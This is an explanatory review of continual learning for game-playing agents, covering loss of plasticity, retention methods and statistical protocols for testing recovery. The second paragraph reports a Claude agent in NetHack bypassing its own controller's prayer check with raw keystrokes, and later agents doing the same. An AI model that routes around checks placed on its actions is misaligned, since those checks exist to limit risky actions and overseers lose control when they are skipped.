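*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that a language-model agent, GPT-6 Astra, finally won NetHack on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 game turns. It used a harness it had written itself, kept its memory in files, and could consult the game's source code. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe such wins as narrow and reliant on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company's search software, Antithesis, finds a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of dungeons. But it explores many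 possible continuations to do so, which an agent in a single live run can't do.

Notes and programs saved in files don't get overwritten when an agent learns something else, but the agent still has to use them. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) gives an example from Claude Opus 5.5. In *NetHack*, prayer heals a character only if the character is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. The agent's controller program refused risky prayers, but in an early run the agent bypassed it with raw keystrokes and died with a score of 576. The agent then added a rule to pray only through the controller. In a later run it followed the rule and scored 25,822, but some later agents bypassed the check and died while praying.

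### When a network stops learning

A network that trains for a long time on changing data can also lose its capacity to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This makes forgetting more serious, because the agent may not be able to relearn what it has lost.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* using Rainbow, a strong reinforcement learning agent for Atari games. The agent played five games in a fixed cycle, with 20 million frames per visit, and kept its weights and its store of recent experience when the game changed. The store held only a million frames, so it contained nothing from a game by the time the agent returned to that game 80 million frames later.

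The researchers compared Rainbow with an idealized agent that forgets everything at each switch and learns every game afresh. They represented this agent by repeating Rainbow's learning curve from its first visit to each game, rather than training a separate agent. If forgetting were Rainbow's only problem, it should have matched that curve on every visit. Instead, it learned more slowly on each return, usually ended with a worse policy, and in some cases eventually stopped improving at all.

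The network's internals help explain this. On the tenth visit to *Alien*, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first, even though the loss had grown. In an agent that played only *Alien* for the same number of frames, they changed 75% as much. In the agent that switched between games, the gradients had nearly vanished, and fewer than 1% of the units in the later layers still produced a nonzero output.

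These units are ReLUs. For inputs $x$, a unit computes $z=w\cdot x+b$ and outputs $h=\max(0,z)$. The gradient for its weights is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h}\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot x,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that is off for every input therefore receives no gradient, however large the loss is. It also passes nothing back to earlier layers, so they learn less too.

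Abbas and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with concatenated ReLUs, or CReLUs:

$$\text{CReLU}(z)=[\max(0,z),\;\max(0,-z)].$$

For $z=-3$, a ReLU outputs 0 and a CReLU outputs the pair (0, 3). One of the two values is nonzero unless $z$ is zero, so some gradient can still flow. With CReLUs, the agent matched or improved on its performance from earlier visits in all five games. A version with fewer weights also kept its plasticity, so the benefit didn't come from a larger network. CReLUs gave no clear advantage to agents that learned a single game from scratch.

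But they didn't prevent forgetting. The agent still had to relearn each game on every visit, and it fell further and further behind agents that had practiced one game without interruption.

Switching between five Atari games is a more drastic change than most patches or new regions. The researchers also cycled agents through different modes of a single game, which is closer to a patch. In *Breakout*, the agent again got worse over repeated visits, especially in modes that changed how the player could control the ball. In *Freeway*, it recovered faster on later visits and did better than before, and in *Space Invaders* it kept playing well in all but one mode. Loss of plasticity is therefore a risk to test for. A single update during a ten-hour run is unlikely to cause it, but it is more likely in an agent that keeps training through years of patches.

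### A game that never resets

In the Atari experiments, the researchers decided when the game changed. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) presents AgarCL, an environment based on the online game *Agar.io* that changes gradually as a result of play. The agent controls a cell that grows by eating food pellets and smaller cells. As the cell grows, it slows down and the camera zooms out, so both the dynamics and the picture change for the same agent. A cell with a mass of 1,000 moves at about a fifth of the speed of a new one, which has a mass of 25.

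Death doesn't reset the game either. The agent returns as a small cell, but the opponent that ate it keeps the extra mass, so one mistake can make the game more dangerous for the agent.

To test whether a fixed policy could keep performing well, Mohamed and colleagues used an easier version of the game with more food, where PPO learned to play reasonably well. They froze copies of the policy after 32 and 48 million steps. Both copies were competitive at first, but their performance then collapsed. With four opponents instead of eight, PPO learned a stable policy that collected food and avoided the other cells. Freezing that policy did not cause a similar collapse, so a game that never resets doesn't always require continual learning.

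Ordinary PPO also had trouble continuing to learn, and its performance began to fall before 100 million frames. Mohamed and colleagues added three methods for preserving plasticity. Shrink and Perturb pulls all the weights toward zero and adds noise, ReDo resets inactive units, and Continual Backpropagation regularly replaces the least useful units. None of the three versions showed the same decline, but their results varied a lot and none played well. In the full game, standard agents failed to learn an effective policy in 160 million frames. The researchers suspect that the main obstacles are exploration and linking actions to distant consequences, which retention and plasticity methods don't address.

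### Choosing a method

It is worth letting the agent collect some experience in the new region before the first update. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this makes early updates less likely to overwrite earlier knowledge. After that, the choice depends mostly on what the developer still has from the original training:

1. **Find out what the agent has lost.** If the updated copy plays worse than the original from savestates in later regions, it needs a retention method. If it has stopped improving in the new region, train a fresh network on the same experience. If the fresh network learns faster, loss of plasticity is the likely cause.
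2. **If the old recordings are available, use rehearsal.** This is the natural default for an imitation policy, whose developer usually has them. The store should cover every region the agent will need later, including rare skills like Sokoban, and leave out places where the old policy was wrong.
3. **If only the old weights remain, try kickstarting.** It suits an agent that already plays reasonably in the states it is visiting. The frozen copy must stay frozen. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found that when the old data was gone, continuing to clone the agent's new experience rapidly erased the pre-trained behavior. Freezing the model of that behavior gave much better results across seven groups of tasks.
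4. **If computing time is very limited, consider EWC.** It needs no old examples during fine-tuning, but the developer has to calculate the $F_i$ values before discarding the data. It beat plain fine-tuning in most of Wołczyk's comparisons but did worse than rehearsal. It also needs a clear point where the old task ends, which AgarCL doesn't have.
5. **Use separate modules only if the software can tell which one to run.** A racing minigame with its own menu could have its own weights, while the rest of the network stays frozen. A separate output layer isn't enough. Wołczyk's robot had one for each task, and plain fine-tuning still erased its skills because the layers underneath were shared.
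6. **Reset parts of the network if it can no longer learn.** A reset restores plasticity but can erase skills, so the network then needs the old policy as a teacher for rehearsal. When Wołczyk and colleagues reset only the last layer of the robot's networks, rehearsal still learned faster than a completely new network, which suggests that the remaining layers held useful features.

Wołczyk and colleagues suggest testing both rehearsal and kickstarting when it isn't clear whether the old policy can be trusted in the new region. If two updated copies do equally well in the caves, results from Shenfeld and colleagues suggest keeping the one whose action probabilities there are closer to the original's. In their experiments, that distance predicted how much a model had forgotten, and measuring it requires no old data.

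## Testing whether the agent has recovered

An agent that gets out of the caves after it is updated may have learned something, or it may have been lucky. To find out, a developer has to run the old and new versions many times from the same starting points. Below, "the frozen agent" is the version before any adaptation, and "the adapted agent" is the version after its weights or harness have been changed.

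### The protocol

1. Before adapting anything, save about 100 starting positions in each region the agent will need, including the old ones, and don't use them for adaptation.
2. Run both agents from each savestate with the same random seed, time limit and check for success.
3. Count successes separately for each region, and note for each start which agent succeeded.
4. Repeat the test at intervals during the adaptation.
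5. Test the adapted agent in the old regions with its updates switched off.
6. Report the hours of play, computing time and human help that the adaptation used.

The test should reseed its random number generator at every savestate. If one generator runs through the whole test, as in the main experiments of Niu and colleagues, an agent that takes longer in one run changes the random events in all the later ones. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) gives each of its 100 episodes its own seed, so a given episode starts in the same world for every version of the agent. It also checks that the agent's stored memory hasn't changed during the test. The policy's own sampling needs a fixed seed too. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a robot policy didn't repeat its actions from an identical start until they fixed that seed.

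Step 5 switches off the updates because an agent could otherwise forget the surface, relearn it within minutes and appear to have lost nothing. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar test on robots that had adapted to increasing extra weight. With the weight gone and the policy's parameters fixed, the robots immediately performed as well as before.

Test results should include any human help, because a person who takes over for three seconds at a wall may have supplied the skill the agent lacked. The cost of learning also matters when two methods end up equally good, so *Agent Plasticity* plots scores on unseen tasks against cumulative cost.

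### An invented example with 100 cave starts

Suppose a developer runs both agents from 100 savestates in the caves:

| | Adapted agent succeeds | Adapted agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent succeeds | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Frozen agent fails | 40 | 52 | 92 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

On the surface, success was 80% before the adaptation and is 71% after it. One way to summarize the cave result is the share of the lost performance that the agent has recovered:

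$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{46-8}{80-8}\approx 53\%.$$

A share of 100% would mean that the agent now does as well in the caves as it originally did on the surface. But the caves may be harder or easier than the surface for any player, so surface success is an imperfect estimate of the best possible result there. If skilled people succeed from only 60 of the cave starts, the agent has recovered 38 of a possible 52 successes, or 73%. If they succeed from 95, it has recovered 44%. The formula should also use the surface result from before the adaptation, which was 80. Using the later result of 71 would raise the share from 53% to 60% only because the agent had become worse on the surface.

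To test whether the gain could be luck, the developer needs only the 42 starts where the two agents had different results. If the adaptation made no difference, each of these starts would be equally likely to favor either agent. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 2 would be

$$2\times\frac{\binom{42}{0}+\binom{42}{1}+\binom{42}{2}}{2^{42}}=\frac{2\times904}{2^{42}}\approx4\times10^{-10}.$$

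This is the exact form of McNemar's test, and the result makes luck a very poor explanation for the gain. The size of the gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 48 points. Even if the 80% figure is exact, that interval puts the recovered share between 38% and 67%.

The drop on the surface needs the same test. Suppose the developer also used 100 starts there. If the adapted agent lost nine of them and gained none, the test gives a probability of 0.4%. If it lost 20 and gained 11, the net drop is the same, but the probability is 15%. Individual outcomes can also change when the success rate does not. When Wang and colleagues rotated a robot's camera by up to two degrees, 8 of the 80 runs ended differently, but the success rate stayed the same.

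These tests evaluate a single adapted agent, and the same method might do much worse with different experience. When Zhang and colleagues let a policy keep learning from reward in a two-room maze, one run never left the first room, another found the doorway after about 350 episodes, and a third found it within 50. A claim about the method therefore requires repeating the whole adaptation several times. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) compares methods over seven shared seeds, using a test that considers all 128 ways of flipping the signs of the seven differences between them. If all seven differences favor one method, the p-value is 2/128, or 1.6%. With five runs, the lowest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 6%, so even five improvements out of five would miss the usual 5% threshold.

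### Three controls

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the adapted agent does better |
|---|---|
| The frozen agent with as many attempts as the adapted agent had | More attempts would have been enough |
| The same adaptation in the unchanged game | Any extra training would have helped |
| A policy retrained offline on the same new data | Ordinary retraining would have worked as well |

For the control in the unchanged game, the developer gives a copy of the agent the same amount of updating on the surface, then tests it in both regions. If the copy's surface success also falls to 71%, the update procedure causes the drop even without cave data. Zhang's control without a shift, described earlier, served the same purpose.

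The offline control separates the value of the new data from the value of learning during play. If offline retraining reaches 70% in the caves, the agent could have learned much more from the data than it did during play. If offline retraining reaches 46%, the same as the adapted agent, the only benefit of adapting during play is that the agent improves sooner, which may still matter a lot in a ten-hour run.

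Zhang and colleagues trained a new model offline on 3,000 episodes under the changed dynamics as a reference. Their adapted models' best scores came within 0.08 of the reference's score on six of eight changes. On the two changes to the simulated arm Reacher, the adapted models reached only 0.76 and 0.69, while the reference scored almost 1. The reference isn't a strict upper limit because it used more data from a different source. Isolating the effect of updating during play would require comparing the adapted models with one retrained on the same 500 episodes.

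### Common errors

#### Counting a retry as adaptation

Suppose an agent tries each cave start eight times while it learns, and the developer counts the start as solved if any attempt succeeds. A frozen agent with an independent 8% chance on each attempt would solve $1-0.92^8$, or 49%, of the starts. That is more than the adapted agent's 46% on single attempts, even though the frozen agent has learned nothing.

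Real attempts aren't independent, so the developer has to run the retries. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model agent without memory on web tasks. It succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 64.3% chance of success, the agent would have solved nearly all the tasks, so the failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. Song and colleagues argue that a self-improvement method should have to beat plain retries under the same conditions.

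*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that a learning loop beat simple retries while using a similar number of attempts or fewer. But that count leaves out the computation used for reflection and training. The paper also notes that an agent that only retries is just as likely to repeat its mistake the next time. Testing the agent once from each of several new starting points would reveal this.

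#### Averaging over regions

In the cave example, the simple average of the success rates in the two regions rises from 44% to 58.5% after adaptation. If the regions are instead weighted by their share of play in the recordings, which was 99% on the surface, the average falls from 79.3% to 70.8%. The developer can't tell from either average whether the agent is now more likely to finish the game, because that depends on the route. If the route has one cave and several surface stretches, each as hard as the ones tested, and the agent gets no retries, the adapted agent is more likely to finish with up to 14 surface stretches and less likely with more.

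*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that giving a frozen language model a record of its past attempts raised its average success across four worlds from about 29% to 46%, but success in one of those worlds stayed at 28.5%.

#### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set

Adaptation produces many versions of the agent, and the best test score among them is partly due to luck. If ten versions all have a true success rate of 46% and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 starts, the highest score will average about 54%. Using the same starts for all ten reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

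*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes how a version tested on too few seeds can look best because of favorable starts. Its researchers found that 50 fixed seeds were enough to detect typical improvements in their environment. It is safer to choose a version on one set of seeds or tasks and test it on another. In *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026), a paper on agents that operate apps, the researchers adapt the agent and choose a version on 40 tasks, then freeze that version before using the 48 test tasks.

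### Performance over time

An average can also hide a decline. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents that all average 10 points while conditions steadily get worse. One agent's score stays level, another's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest but ends lowest. The paper proposes comparing agents by their scores over time.

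If the tester controls when the change happens, two copies of the agent play a deterministic game with the same seeds, and only one of them meets the change, at time $T$. Both copies behave identically until then, so the average effect of the change is

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{changed}}(t>T)]-\mathbb{E}[X_{\text{unchanged}}(t>T)],$$

where $X(t)$ is the score in episode $t$. If the tester can't control the timing, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend forecasting the next 100 episodes from the scores so far, with 99% prediction intervals. An agent counts as significantly better only if its forecast is higher and the intervals don't overlap. The forecast $h$ episodes ahead is

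$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t+(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,b_t,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the current level, $b_t$ is the trend per episode, and $\phi$ is a number below 1 that makes the trend fade. With a level of 50, a trend of $-2$ and $\phi=0.9$, the forecast settles at about 32. It would be too optimistic for an agent whose performance keeps collapsing.

Fujimoto and colleagues tried this on nine Atari games with agents trained by PPO and by A2C, another reinforcement learning method. Each agent played 100 games, and an adversarial method altered the pixels from the 50th game on. Scores generally fell further as the alterations grew stronger. PPO agents generally did no better than A2C agents after the change, and they lost far more than A2C agents did in *Qbert* and *Space Invaders*. When the alterations came at random times instead, PPO usually had the higher forecast, though the difference was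 significant only in *Pong*. PPO seems to have made up for its losses whenever the picture was normal.

None of these agents kept learning, so the experiments measure how much a change hurts performance, not how well an agent recovers. To measure recovery, a developer could add a copy of the agent that faces the same change and adapts to it. The benefit of adapting would be how much better this copy performs than the frozen copy in the changed game, and the remaining loss would be how much worse it performs than the copy in the unchanged game. In a long game, repeated measurements should all use the same set of savestates, because later chapters may be harder regardless of the change.

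The order of the starts also matters if the agent learns during the test. Niu and colleagues divided 150 episodes into three blocks and ran them in three rotated orders, so that each block appeared once in every position. Each stage's average therefore covers all 150 episodes, so easier episodes can't explain a rise from one stage to the next.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer in *Doom*

*COOM*, by Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, provides standard measures for an agent that learns several tasks in a row. Its benchmark has sequences of *Doom* tasks. In one sequence, the goal is always to find and shoot enemies, but the textures, the enemies and the height of the view change. In another, the goal changes as well, for instance from hunting enemies to hiding from them. The agents train by reinforcement learning for 200,000 steps per task.

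Success $S_i$ on task $i$ runs from 0 for a random agent to 1 for an agent that trained on that task until it stopped improving. Forgetting is the drop between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence:

$$F_i=S_i(\text{end of task }i)-S_i(\text{end of sequence}).$$

Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks helped the agent learn a new one. If $A_i$ is the average success while the agent learns task $i$, and $B_i$ is the same average for an agent that learns it from scratch, then

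$$FT_i=\frac{A_i-B_i}{1-B_i}.$$

With $A_i=0.6$ and $B_i=0.4$, for example, transfer is 0.33. A negative value means that the earlier learning got in the way. The averages for the two eight-task sequences were:

| Method | Forgetting, new visuals | Transfer, new visuals | Forgetting, new goals | Transfer, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| L2 (penalizes changes to weights) | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.32 |
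| PackNet (freezes important weights after each task) | −0.01 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| ClonEx-SAC (clones saved examples of old tasks) | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The L2 penalty prevented forgetting but made new goals harder to learn, so a report needs both measures. Low forgetting can also mean that the agent had learned little to begin with. On a much harder sequence, plain fine-tuning had a forgetting score of only 0.10, but its average performance was 0.02. COOM also gives the agent the identity of its current task, which PackNet depends on, but in a long game the agent isn't always told that the rules have changed.

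### Learning one game and playing another

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve without outside help. It uses two games from each of five series, including *Pokémon*, *Legend of Zelda* and *Bomberman*. An agent may explore the first game of a series but gets no reward, demonstrations or instructions. It then has to complete 50 short tasks in that game and 50 in the other, for a total of 500 across the five series.

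Each task starts from a savestate and allows 75 button presses, or about 24 seconds of game time. Typical tasks are fishing for a Pokémon, unlocking a door or using a bomb to activate a switch. A person completed every task beforehand. The software detects success by comparing part of the screen with a stored image, without relying on the agent's own assessment.

Before any exploration, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. Ashok and colleagues then tried three ways of learning from exploration with Gemma-4-31B, which started at 40.7%:

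- A model that predicted the next screen for each button lowered average completion by 3.4%, because its predictions weren't accurate enough.
- Practicing tasks that the agent had set itself, then cloning the attempts it judged successful, lowered completion to 22.6%. The drop was always larger in the unseen game of a series. The researchers suspect that the agent often misjudged its own success.
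- Rewarding exploration for reaching unusual screens, then having the model write a guide from what it found, raised completion to 41.5%.

The researchers describe the last result as a 2% improvement, but this is a relative figure, equal to a gain of 0.8 percentage points, or four tasks out of 500. Results also varied widely between games. Completion rose from 72% to 88% in *Bomberman Pocket* but fell by a relative 17% in *Pokémon Crystal*. According to its project page, *GameBoyWorlds* allows agents unlimited time in the training games, so anyone reporting a gain should also report how much play it took.

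These were fast, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may score higher. But a stronger model may also know more about a game before playing it, which can look like adaptation. To check, Ashok and colleagues asked models how to progress through four *Pokémon* games. The models knew nearly every step in the official games *Red* and *Crystal*, but less than 30% in the fan-made games *Brown* and *Prism*. An agent using Gemini 3.6 Flash quickly obtained its first Pokémon in both official games but never obtained one in either fan-made game. In *Brown*, it spent its first 100 steps in the starting town, while the professor who hands out the first Pokémon was in the next town south.
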